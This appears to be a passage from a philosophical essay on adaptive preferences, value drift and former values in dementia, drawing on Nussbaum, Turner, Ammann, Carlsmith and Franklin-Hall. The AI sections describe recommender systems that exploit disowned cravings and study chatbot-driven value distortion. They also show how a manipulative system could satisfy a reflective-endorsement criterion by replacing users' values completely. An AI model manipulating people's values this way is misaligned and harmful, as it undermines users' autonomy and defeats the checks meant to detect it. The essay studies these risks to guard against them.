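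Martha Nussbaum discusses graver cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they seem not to have felt angry about these conditions or considered them unhealthy.

The argument from non-endorsement doesn't imply that losing an endorsed preference is always a loss. But if what matters is what a person endorses, it is hard to explain why these women lost nothing of value when they stopped accepting their conditions. They became less content, at least until the water improved. Most of us would still count the change as a gain, because they came to see that they lacked something they needed.

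In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions unfavourable to that flourishing, and would probably change if the person could examine it in better conditions. Khader doesn't think that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. For example, a woman who eats last so that her husband will let her keep her job may know that this is the best bargain available to her.

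Others have defended adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner argues that many are rational, and that a person has reason to pursue those she would endorse on reflection. Dale Dorsey argues that a preference doesn't lose its authority because it is adaptive. Heathwood takes a similar view of desires that advertising creates. He argues that if he buys a gadget because of a late-night infomercial and remains happy with it, he is better off, even though the desire arose in an objectionable way.

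Everyday cases support these defences. A pianist who injures her hand may take up composing because she can no longer perform, and come to love it. She would keep composing even if her hand recovered. If she lost her love of composing, it would be absurd to tell her that she had lost nothing because she had only been making the best of her injury.

The women in Andhra Pradesh were different because they lacked clean water, not just because they had adapted. So the origin of a preference is mainly a reason for caution. When someone has had few options, her endorsement is weaker evidence that the preference is good for her, and we should look at what she lacks. Bruckner's appeal to reflection is less reassuring here, since a person who has never known anything better may reflect carefully and still endorse having too little.

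Heathwood describes an extreme kind of adaptation. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you don't want. You can never go back, but a pill will gradually make you want the new life, and you will satisfy far more of your desires than you do now. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting. He also says he wouldn't accept, and refusing doesn't seem irrational to him. If he is right on both counts, people can reasonably want to keep their present attachments even when losing them would raise their well-being.

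### How often people act on preferences they disown

Social media provides some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare what people do with what they say they want. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a time and let some set limits on their future screen time.

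Participants who had been paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Those who were given the option to limit their use also used it substantially less. Someone content with her habits would have little reason to set limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used an economic model of these results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

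That figure depends on the model. Also, a self-control problem is not quite the same as a preference the person does not endorse. Someone who wants to spend an hour a day on Instagram and spends ninety minutes may fully endorse the first hour. She would probably lose nothing she cared about if she lost only the urge to stay for the last half hour, but if she lost all interest in Instagram, she might also lose touch with friends.

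In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the most recent tweets from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely users were to respond to them. It showed users more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

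Milli and colleagues also considered ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. Users would see less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with their existing views. So even the preferences people state may have drawbacks. A user who says she doesn't want to see a furious tweet has also only given her view of the tweet. She may never have asked herself whether she endorses her urge to read it.

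As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, many designers of recommendation systems assume that the item people are most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. A common model of choice in machine learning allows for mistakes by making the probability of choosing an option c proportional to

exp(β · U(c))

Here U(c) is how much the person values the option, and β is how reliably she chooses what she values more. If Ana opens her feed instead of a novel on nine evenings out of ten, the model implies that she values the feed more than the novel by (ln 9)/β, about 2.2/β. The model gives the same result even if she regrets the choice every time.

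The model assumes that departures from what people value are random, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that many are systematic. If Ana's craving for admiration leads her to check her feed for praise every evening, more data will only raise the probability the model assigns to her valuing the feed. If the craving then faded and she went back to her novels, her choices alone would suggest that her values had changed, though she might say that she was at last doing what she had valued all along.

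## When the standard of endorsement changes too

If Ana's craving for admiration faded, she could judge the change by her opinion of the craving, which would have stayed the same. Sometimes the opinion changes along with the value. Suppose Ana's concern for strangers fades, and over the same years she comes to think that people who worry about strangers are self-righteous. If we ask her at fifty whether she endorses the change, she will say yes, but she will be judging it by a standard she acquired during the change.

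If her concern had faded but her opinion had stayed the same, she might have minded, like the person in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about getting used to inequality. If only her opinion had changed, she would still feel the concern but would have begun to disown it. When both change together, she no longer has the concern or the opinion that could have led her to object.

Her approval doesn't show that the change was bad, either. A man who grew up despising foreigners may lose both his contempt and his belief that they deserve it, and he will also approve of the change afterwards. Paul and Sunstein noticed the same difficulty with nudges that change the values people use to judge those nudges. Since people approve of good and bad changes alike, we need another way to tell them apart, and an obvious one is to look at how the change came about.

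### Alice and Rick

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, describes a change of this kind step by step. He uses "shard theory", which holds that a person's values consist of many learned influences on her decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in particular situations. When something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that it treats as responsible. For example, a child who enjoys a lollipop becomes more likely to pick up the next one she sees.

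Turner defines value drift as a substantial change, caused by such reinforcement, in the "balance of power" among the shards active in everyday situations. Drift in this sense can be good, as in his example of anger management.

His main case is Alice, an atheist who is dating Rick, a religious man:

1. Alice finds it rewarding to be with Rick, so she develops shards for making him happy and for being liked by him.
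2. Rick would be happy if she converted, so these shards favour converting.
3. Her other values would resist the idea of changing her religion to please a boyfriend, so she never seriously considers it in those terms.
4. She thinks of other reasons to go to church with him. It would be respectful, it might be interesting, they would spend more time together, and she could leave if she noticed that she was being persuaded.
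5. She goes and has a good time, which reinforces going.
6. Her interest in religion grows into a shard of its own, and she converts.

Turner regards the reasons in the fourth step as rationalisations, which persuade Alice because they hide where she is heading. Before her first visit, she would have refused to convert for Rick's sake, but afterwards she may believe she has found the truth and be grateful to him.

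Readers of Turner's account questioned the idea that some shards hide their planning from others. One argued that all of Alice's shards draw on the same picture of the world. If the shards concerned with Rick can foresee that churchgoing will lead to conversion, her atheism shard should foresee it too and resist churchgoing just as strongly. Turner replied that some planning may be unconscious and so inaccessible to some shards, but he admits that he is confused about how the concealment would work.

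Another reader thought Alice had no plan to conceal and was only imagining fragments of possible futures. In this account, she likes the idea of sitting close to Rick in church but not the idea of converting, so she settles on a combination that none of her values strongly opposes. A third reader suggested that she may just feel a pang of longing when Rick seems distant and be drawn to whatever relieves it.

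These simpler accounts are more plausible, but they make Alice's conversion harder to judge. If part of her was steering her towards it, we could call it self-deception. If not, she went to church with someone she was fond of and came to like it. Many sincere converts could say the same.

Turner's definition also leaves out some changes. One reader asked how it applies to someone who changes her values after reading a philosophy book, and another pointed out that a person's values can change without any reward as her understanding of the world changes. Where the definition does apply, it doesn't separate gains from losses, since the same six steps could have led Alice to care about the homeless people whom Rick's church feeds.

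Turner suggests a way to influence what one comes to value. When a friend praised his writing, he tried to concentrate on the careful thinking behind it, so that the pleasure would reinforce that thinking rather than a desire for approval. He admits this is a hunch. Alice could try something similar by asking whether she enjoys the service or just Rick's company, and attending without him for a month. She would learn most from this early on, because she may later come to enjoy both.

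### Surviving the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't depend on whether Alice approves. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he describes "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the available information relevant to a desire, at times when that information could affect her. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. Nobody may push her towards a conclusion with praise, authority or loaded language, so any change has to come from the facts.

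Alice would test her new faith by thinking about the evidence for and against it, how much she had wanted to please Rick, and what she would probably believe if she had met someone else. If the faith then faded, it would fail the test, however firmly she endorses it now. The test also applies to her old atheism, which might fail if it came from disliking one strict teacher. It also gives the right result for the man who despised foreigners, if he did so because he believed false stories about them.

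The test doesn't rule out desires produced by very thorough conditioning, though. Brandt accepts that a desire counts as rational if no amount of information would remove it, even if the person acquired it in an unfortunate way. So an indoctrinated desire would fail the test only if information could remove it.

Vivid information can also destroy desires that seem sensible. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people's bodies as they eat might no longer be able to bear eating with others. We wouldn't conclude that it was irrational to enjoy dinner with friends.

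David Velleman pointed out another problem, which is that people can represent the same facts vividly in different ways. Ana might give more after picturing one hungry child she could feed, and stop giving after picturing the millions she couldn't. Both pictures are accurate, so if they leave her with different desires, no single set of desires "survives the facts", and whoever chooses the pictures strongly influences what she ends up wanting.

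### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Brandt's test concerns what would happen to a value under scrutiny, while Agnes Callard is more interested in how people acquire new values on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more to classical music than she can hear. The student can't fully explain why she should listen, because she will understand the reason only once she loves the music. But she would be disappointed to get an easy grade without hearing anything new.

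Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". They depend partly on what the student already cares about and partly on a value she hopes to grasp later. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, or try to impress her teacher, while seeing both as temporary aids.

In aspiration, the later self sets the standard. The student thinks her present taste is inadequate and tries to live up to the taste of the person she hopes to become. If she succeeds and is glad, her approval carries some weight, because her earlier self already wanted this kind of change and worked for it.

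Alice might have gone to church because she thought Rick saw something there that she couldn't, and wanted to learn to see it. Her wish to please him would then be like the student's chocolate. In Turner's version, she tells herself that she will leave if she notices herself being persuaded, so she is guarding against the change rather than working towards it. Both Alices could attend the same services and end up with the same faith, but only the first would have aspired to it.

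Callard is explaining how someone can rationally come to value something new. She isn't proposing aspiration as a test for every change in values, and it would be too strict as one. Rafael never set out to care about football, and nothing was wrong with how he came to care about it. Most people's values probably change more like his did than like the music student's.

It would also be too lenient. A recruit to a violent movement might feel that he doesn't yet understand the older members' devotion, so he studies their books, copies their habits and hopes one day to hate as purely as they do. He seems to be doing what the music student does. We could say that he isn't aspiring because hatred has no value for him to grasp, but that would rely on an independent standard of what is valuable, and the way he changed would no longer settle the matter.

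### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann tries to assess how values change without first deciding which values are good. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that people's values are malleable and can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Just as a government can win a fair election and still govern badly, a person can acquire a foolish value legitimately.

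Ammann compares Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz. Suppose Daniel went to concerts with a friend, paid attention, and could have stopped whenever he liked, while Elsa joined a group that cut her off from her family and was kind to her only when she praised jazz. We want to object to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's, whatever we think of jazz. Ammann thinks the difference lies largely in how far each of them determined the process. Daniel's change passes that test, but Elsa's fails it even if she now has excellent taste.

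Alice falls somewhere between them. Nobody isolated or threatened her, and she could have stayed at home on Sundays. But she didn't see where her visits were leading, and if she had, she might have stopped.

One reader of Ammann's argument raised the case of antidepressants, which can change what a person cares about without any reasoning on her part. If that makes the change illegitimate, people with depression seem to have a reason to refuse treatment. Taking the drug voluntarily may not be enough to make the change legitimate, since a person might not know that it will cause psychosis in her case. Another reader suggested that some illegitimate changes may be acceptable. Someone might endorse a change both now and after ideal reflection, even though she had no chance to correct its course as it happened.

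Ammann can accept that kind of case because she assesses the procedure, not the result. But that means we can't tell from a change's legitimacy whether it is a loss. A selfish man who becomes generous after a head injury has no say in the change, yet he and others may gain a great deal from it.

Self-determination is also hard to assess once a change is under way. After two years in the group, Elsa may freely choose to stay, using values she acquired in the first year. To judge her choice, we would have to look back to when she still had her old values. At that point, Elsa was isolated and pressured, whereas Alice was invited to church.

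Ammann also thinks that AI systems must not hinder legitimate changes in people's values, just as they must not cause illegitimate ones. Friends and relatives could follow the same advice. If Alice's atheist friends had kept her away from everyone religious, they would have preserved her values by making it harder for her to find out whether she was wrong. Likewise, the document that protected the Nineteenth Century Russian's ideals from his middle-aged self would also have stopped him from acting on anything he had learned about landowning or the peasants' own wishes.

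### When reflection ends in different places

We might hope to settle such cases by asking what Alice would think after ideal reflection. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that what a person ought to value depends on what an idealised version of her would value, perhaps one who knew all the facts and had thought about them for as long as she liked.

Carlsmith raises the difficulty that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different values. Ana could spend a year thinking alone, or a year living among the people her donations help. She could read the critics of charity before its defenders, or after them. One of these processes might convince her to give away much more, and another to put her family first. Each idealised Ana would approve of her own conclusion and might think the other's was mistaken.

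The actual Ana has to choose a procedure for deciding which of them to trust. She might ask which procedure she would choose after reflecting, but that reflection would need a procedure too. At some point, she has to rely on her present view of what counts as thinking well.

The procedures may give the same answers to most questions. Where they differ, Carlsmith considers accepting that there may be no single answer. He also thinks a person may have to take an active part in deciding what she stands for, rather than just wait to find out what some ideal self would say.

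Appealing to a much wiser version of oneself would not remove the difficulty. If she had come to value something that now seems bizarre, we would want to know whether she had understood something we haven't, or whether an argument had changed her values the way a drug might. But we hoped to use ideal reflection to make that very distinction.

A participant in an online discussion gave the example of two men who reflect on honour killings. Abdul, who grew up in an extremist village, decides that they are wrong, while Bruce, who grew up in England, decides that they are right. If the two men reflected equally carefully, a test based only on the procedure must treat them alike. Most of us would suspect that Bruce's reflection went wrong somewhere, mainly because of his conclusion. This can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to check a calculation that gives a shop a negative number of customers,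 but it means we are no longer judging the procedure alone.

Carlsmith's argument still allows for better and worse evidence. We can trust a change in values more if it would survive several kinds of reflection, and more still if it would survive both reflection that starts from the old values and reflection that starts from the new ones. Suppose we could tell the atheist Alice exactly how she would come to believe, give her plenty of time to think about it, and then tell the religious Alice the same things. If both concluded that her faith was well founded, that would be much stronger evidence than the convert's approval alone. If each kept her own view, we would have learned little. But an aspirant might fail this test unfairly, because her earlier self may be unable to appreciate the new value however much we tell her about it.

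### Using regret to detect distorted values

Researchers who study real conversations can't run idealised reflection, so they have to settle for signs they can observe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI system Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. On a set that people also rated, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

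One of their measures is the potential for distorted value judgements, which depends on how far users let the AI make moral judgements for them. There is none if someone asks whether to end a relationship and Claude helps her work out what matters to her. It is severe if she says she trusts Claude's judgement more than her own, or accepts one verdict after another about her divorce, her children and her career. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Where the potential was moderate or severe, users nearly always asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disagreed with the answers.

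The other measure covers distortion that has actually happened, and its criteria are much stricter. The user must have adopted a value or moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from genuine moral learning, in which the user thinks about the AI's view, integrates it with her own and feels that the result represents her values, even if she has changed her position. They treat pushing back, feeling clearer or relieved, and saying "I've decided" as signs of learning, and "You convinced me" as a less encouraging sign. A change that follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake doesn't count as distortion.

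| What the AI may have distorted | What the criteria require | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | The user accepts something false, with or without regret | 0.048 per cent |
| Actions | The user acts on the AI's influence and regrets it or says the action wasn't true to them | 0.018 per cent |
| Value judgements | The user adopts a value and later regrets or disavows it | None detected |

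Sharma and colleagues don't conclude from the last result that no values were distorted. They looked at each conversation separately, and a user who regrets taking Claude's moral advice may never come back to say so. The classifiers also make mistakes, and other AI systems may have different effects on different users. Sharma and colleagues also report that, in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with distorted value judgements had unusually low approval, so they evidently found some cases there.

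Requiring regret creates a more basic problem. Suppose a chatbot, rather than Rick, had led Alice to religion. She might feel relieved, say that she had made up her own mind, and see her faith as an expression of her deepest values. By these criteria, she would appear to have learned something. Sharma and colleagues recognise that distortion can happen without awareness, and compare it to how people can "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise only years later. But some people never realise, so the criteria can't count them as cases of distortion.

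The criteria for beliefs avoid this problem because they require the belief to be false. A user who wrongly thinks the police are secretly following him can therefore count as misled even while he thanks Claude for confirming it. Most users whose beliefs had been distorted still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, and rated conversations with distorted beliefs had higher approval than average. But there is no agreed way to show that a value is false, so the researchers had to rely on users to complain about their own values, and the users whose values have changed most thoroughly are the least likely to complain.

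The measure of potential is more useful here because it is based on how the user reaches her judgements, not on whether she later regrets them. It is closer to Ammann's approach. But it measures only a risk, since someone can defer to a good adviser and end up with better values. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't necessarily a problem.

### Judging by the final preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how AI systems may change what people want. One of these limits, "reflective endorsement", is meant to prevent systems from satisfying people's momentary preferences in ways they will regret. Let τ stand for everything that happens up to some time T, including changes in the person's preferences, and let θ_T be the preferences she has at T. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is with τ, judging by θ_T. It is high if she would then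 prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The system meets the requirement if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction we are prepared to tolerate.

This would count against a feed that kept Ana scrolling every evening if she looked back on the year with regret. But θ_T is one of the things that the system can change. Suppose a system is gradually replacing a person's values, and m is the proportion it has replaced, from 0 to 1. To have a complaint, she needs both something to complain about, which grows with m, and enough of her old values to mind, which shrinks as m grows. We can represent this crudely as

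D = 40 × m × (1 − m)

If we tolerate a dissatisfaction of 2, the results are as follows:

| Proportion of values replaced | Dissatisfaction at the end | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 10 | No |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | No |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |

The formula is only an illustration, but the same thing will happen whenever people lose the ability to object as their values change. If reflective endorsement were the only test, a manipulation would fail it when half finished but pass once it had succeeded. A system that had already changed people's values too much could then meet the requirement by changing them further.

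Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would catch the manipulation if the person spent several months half-changed and unhappy about it. It might not catch a change like Alice's, because she could be content with each step as she took it.

They don't rely on reflective endorsement alone, though, and some of their other requirements would do better. One limits how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. This could rule out replacing 95 per cent of someone's values, however pleased she was. But because it limits the size of a change, it could also rule out an inspiring teacher's influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, which helps only if we already think the tutor's influence is acceptable. Their formula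 also compares average preferences, which might not move if a system were equally likely to push Alice towards religion or the same distance away from it.

Another requirement is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would stop a chatbot from converting Alice with invented miracles, but not with a one-sided selection of true stories. By design, the requirement doesn't apply to moral disagreements.

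The remaining two requirements offer less protection once a manipulation is complete. One limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Alice might feel a great deal of conflict during the change, but if it happened smoothly she could end up more at peace than before. The other requires the system to keep her options open when it is uncertain about what she wants. This would help early on, while she still had doubts, but after her conversion she might have none, and the system would have less reason to keep those options open.

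Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires moral commitments beyond their framework. They note that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. A system that helped a violent man become gentle might change his preferences as much as one that made a gentle man violent, and both men might be glad of it afterwards.

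## Values lost to dementia

A religious convert can usually still explain what she saw in her old way of life. Someone with advanced dementia may be just as content with her changed values but not know what she used to care about or why. Philosophers have debated this case in detail, partly because relatives and doctors have to decide whether a patient's old values still count.

### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. According to Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022), she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order, and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

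In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had signed an advance directive telling doctors not to give her life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae 2018) supposes that she did so because she thought a worthwhile life required self-awareness. If Margo now catches pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

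Dworkin answers by distinguishing two kinds of interest. We have experiential interests in things we do because we like the experience, such as eating when we are hungry. We have critical interests in things that we think make our lives genuinely better, and that we would be mistaken not to care about. Ana's interest in football is mostly experiential, and she wouldn't be mistaken if she stopped enjoying it. Her interest in being a good sister is critical.

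On Dworkin's view, Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests. But she still has those interests, because they concern her whole life, including the part she is living now. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins 2014) quotes his comparison of the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the whole work. Dworkin thinks critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and concludes that it would be best for Margo to die. The same reasoning can favour treatment. It may be better for a woman who has fought against hopeless odds all her life to fight death to the end, even when she is unconscious.

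### The Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood

Dworkin also thinks Margo's right to run her own life requires doctors to follow her directive. He defended this kind of right earlier, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin 1986), with the example of a Jehovah's Witness. Because his faith forbids blood transfusions, the man signs a document refusing them even if he later asks for one. He then needs blood to survive and begs for it.

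If the man is thinking clearly, Dworkin would give him the blood, because he is still in charge of his life and may go back on his earlier refusal. Dworkin would withhold it if the accident that made the man need blood had also deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered. For Dworkin, the difference is whether the man was able to change his mind when he asked. The man's future regret doesn't explain it, since Dworkin would give blood to a clear-headed man who was sure to regret it the next day. Once dementia has taken away a person's ability to change her mind, she cannot cancel the decisions she made before.

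The clear-headed man's case shows that future regret isn't enough to justify withholding the blood, but regret may still matter when the patient is deranged. The deranged man will get his convictions back and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo will never again care about what she signed the directive to protect.

This argument also applies to few people. Dworkin requires an actual past decision that took the patient's present circumstances into account, and most people with dementia never made one. For everyone else, we have to ask what is good for them and whether their old values help determine it.

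### Whether patients can still set their own interests

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser holds that patients' interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities. In a 1986 passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, she says that dignity and privacy may be essential to the average person's well-being, but that it is "nonsense" to claim they affect many severely impaired patients. Dresser also objects, as Byers (2020) explains in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, that directives like Margo's can't be well informed, because people don't know before developing dementia how it will change what they value and appreciate.

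Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's theory but disputes his claims about patients. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things and so generate critical interests. Carter lists three features that separate such values from mere desires. The person thinks she is right to hold them, they are tied to her sense of self-worth, and it matters to her that she lives up to them whatever she experiences as a result.

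None of these features requires a view of one's whole life. A woman who has forgotten her career may still think it important to be kind to the other residents, and be ashamed when she snaps at one of them. She may need help to act on her values, but they are still hers. If Margo is like this woman, then on Jaworska's account we can judge what is good for her by her present values, and need not consult the directive.

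Carter suggests how Dworkin could reply. If someone took a hallucinogen and announced values that clashed with everything she had stood for, we wouldn't treat them as genuinely hers. Dementia alters the mind too, so perhaps the values it produces aren't genuine either. But Carter rejects the standard behind this reply, that a person's genuine values are those that fit into a coherent life. Illness, bereavement and outside events disrupt most people's plans, and people often stop caring about things that once seemed central to them. The comparison is also weak because the drug wears off, while someone with dementia who has spent five years caring about her fellow residents has had time to build a life around that concern.

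### Mr Amato's privacy and Ms Bell's heirlooms

Franklin-Hall thinks life-and-death choices distort this debate, so he starts with two everyday cases. In the first, Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, has made friends in his care home and enjoys the group activities. He also walks around the common areas half undressed and has little privacy in his room. The administrators don't worry about this because he doesn't seem to mind. His children are upset because they know he used to think privacy and propriety were essential to a dignified life.

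Ms Bell has fairly advanced dementia and lives at home with the help of carers. Her daughter Claire notices that some family heirlooms are missing and at first suspects the carers of theft, but Ms Bell has been giving them to neighbours and friends, and loves doing it. Claire doesn't particularly want the heirlooms herself, but she knows that her mother once cared a great deal about passing them on to her children. When Claire brings this up, Ms Bell usually laughs it off and changes the subject.

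Franklin-Hall distinguishes three models of how former values bear on a person's good:

- On the Presentist Model, which Dresser holds, they don't bear on it at all. If Mr Amato can no longer care about privacy, he no longer has an interest in it.
- On the Status Model, a person's present outlook has sole authority as long as she can form attitudes of the right kind. Her former values count only once she can't. Dworkin and Jaworska both hold versions of this model. He requires a view of one's life as a whole, while she at first required only the ability to value and later only the ability to care.
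- On the Revision Model, which Franklin-Hall defends, we consider each former value separately and ask whether the person could have revised it.

He has several objections to the Status Model, including that it doesn't explain why former values should matter when a person's mind gets worse but not while the person is healthy.

The Status Model also makes one value depend on unrelated ones. Ms Henderson gave a tenth of her income to her church and meant to do so for life, but because of dementia she no longer understands that commitment. According to the model, whether she still has an interest in giving depends on whether she can still value or care about anything else, such as her garden. This seems arbitrary, especially if the donations wouldn't interfere with anything she now cares about.

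Suppose that at eighty-five Ms Bell has stopped caring about the heirlooms but still cares about making people happy, and that by eighty-eight she can't be said to care about anything. Jaworska's later version of the model also has the strange implication that keeping the heirlooms in the family is not in her interests at eighty-five but is again at eighty-eight. Someone looking after her at eighty-five might even have to lock the heirlooms away to protect an interest she would later regain.

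| Ms Bell's situation | Presentist Model | Status Model (the ability to care) | Revision Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 85, she can't understand why the heirlooms mattered, but cares about pleasing others | No interest in keeping them | No interest in keeping them | An interest in keeping them |
| At 88, she no longer cares about anything | No interest | An interest | An interest |
| At 70, before her dementia, she had decided they were clutter | No interest | No interest | No interest |

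Dworkin's version avoids most of this coming and going because it relies on former values sooner. But it then gives no weight to the critical interests Ms Bell has now, including any she has in giving presents to her friends.

### Losing a value without revising it

Franklin-Hall agrees that we should normally go by a person's present values. His reason is that valuing something involves judging what is good or worthwhile for one's life, and people make such judgements by building on or replacing earlier ones. If we weighed Ana's old values alongside her new ones, we would ignore that she has made up her mind. He doesn't assume that her new values are better, since people's judgement can get worse.

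This reason no longer applies when a person can't understand and appreciate why she held a value. It would make no sense to ask her why she changed her mind, so in Franklin-Hall's terms she is not "answerable" for the change. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says of such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". Her old value is still her last real judgment, and it gives her an "enduring interest" in what she valued.

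Appreciating a value takes feeling as well as understanding. Mr Amato may still know what privacy is but no longer be able to feel any concern for it. Don, another of Franklin-Hall's characters, meant to stay a bachelor all his life. He is now happy with his wife and child and finds his old outlook quite alien. But he can still see what was attractive about having no family responsibilities, so he is answerable for the change. A woman who loses all her memories in an accident but can otherwise think normally is also answerable for changes in her values, because someone can tell her what she used to value and she can reconsider it.

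A person is also answerable for losing an ideal if she let it fade while busy with other things, as long as she could have thought about it. If Ana's concern for strangers faded this way, she would have no enduring interest in helping them. But Franklin-Hall is asking only whether fulfilling her old value would still be good for Ana. Even if it wouldn't, strangers would lose her help, and she might have become a worse person.

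It can be hard to tell whether a patient has lost a value or revised it. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh opposes giving decisive weight to the preferences people had when their dementia began, because living with dementia may teach a person something that changes what she wants. Franklin-Hall accepts that this may happen but thinks we can sometimes infer what caused a change. If a woman who was devoted to her grandchildren no longer recognises them, her family won't conclude that she has decided they don't matter.

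### Which former values endure

Many former values stop applying even when the person isn't answerable for losing them. Wendy Mitchell, who has written about her life with early-stage dementia, used to enjoy the bustle of a city and now sometimes spends hours looking out of a window. If she valued the city because of how it made her feel, that value no longer applies, just as Ana's desire for football matters only while she has it. Franklin-Hall also sets aside values that belong to one stage of life. In her sixties, Jane might have hated the idea of depending on others, but she might accept it in her nineties. A value also counts for less if it rests on a false prediction, for example that life with dementia is always miserable.

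The values most likely to endure concern something other than the person's own enjoyment. She may have a project that others could protect or finish, or want her grandchildren to visit even if they come to seem like strangers. She may see something as important to a group she identifies with, as Ms Bell did with the heirlooms. She may want others to treat her a certain way throughout her life, as Mr Amato did, or hold an ideal, such as staying faithful to her wedding vows even if she forgets that she is married. Ordinary moral standards don't endure in the same way, because she may no longer be responsible for what she does.

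Franklin-Hall gives more weight to the former values a person had thought about carefully, which are often their views about their life as a whole. But if someone had a few idle notions about the good life and had thought much harder about their daily commitments, the commitments count for more. Some people would want their families to go by whatever they care about after developing dementia, and Franklin-Hall holds that this wish could also be an enduring interest.

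Present interests still count alongside enduring ones. If a scholar can no longer care about his research but enjoys his family more than ever, his relatives can both get his last book published and visit him often. When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before the dementia began. This earlier self watches her present self, sympathises with what she cares about now, and knows that she is about to become her. We then ask what the earlier self would want. The earlier Ms Bell might be touched by her neighbours' pleasure and ask Claire only to save her grandmother's clock.

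This procedure favours the earlier self, because she is the one who answers. Franklin-Hall admits this but sees no alternative, since only a person without the impairment can consider both points of view.

That bias can be disturbing. Suppose a father refused for thirty years to see his son because the son was gay. Dementia then leaves the father unable to understand his objection, and he is delighted whenever his son visits. He never revised his old view, so it seems to give him an enduring interest in keeping his son away, and his earlier self might insist on that. Franklin-Hall could reply as he does about Friedrich, who despised old people and thought that nobody should care what he wanted once he was old. Franklin-Hall would discount or ignore that value because it is so unreasonable. This seems right for the father too. But then we judge whether the father lost anything worth keeping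 mainly by what his value was worth, and much less by how he lost it.

Some people with dementia may feel that so much attention to their former values belittles them. Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes that she finds meaning in the present and not in past events. Byers similarly complains that philosophers who defend directives like Margo's treat dementia as damaging the value of the life before it, and give very little weight to how happy the patient is now. Among others, she criticizes Norman Cantor, who wants people to be able to refuse food and water in advance for a certain stage of dementia. He cares a great deal about how others will remember his personality. The complaint applies less to Franklin-Hall, because he counts the patient's present concerns among her interests. Mr Amato also loses much less by having his door closed than Margo would by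 being refused antibiotics.

### Hawkins's case for present values

Hawkins argues that former values never determine what is good for a person now. Her main example is Rupina, who signed a directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Rupina knew that some people with dementia are happy, but she didn't want her life to end with a demented phase. She is now in the middle stage of the disease, enjoys her life most of the time, and is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her if she catches pneumonia. Hawkins leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy might still require doctors to follow the directive.

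Hawkins relies on what she calls the nonalienness principle, which says that something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if they respond positively to it then, or would if they knew about it. Hawkins also argues that whatever is good for someone must be good for them at some particular time. Rupina would not welcome being left to die, so it can't be good for her, however well it would complete her life.

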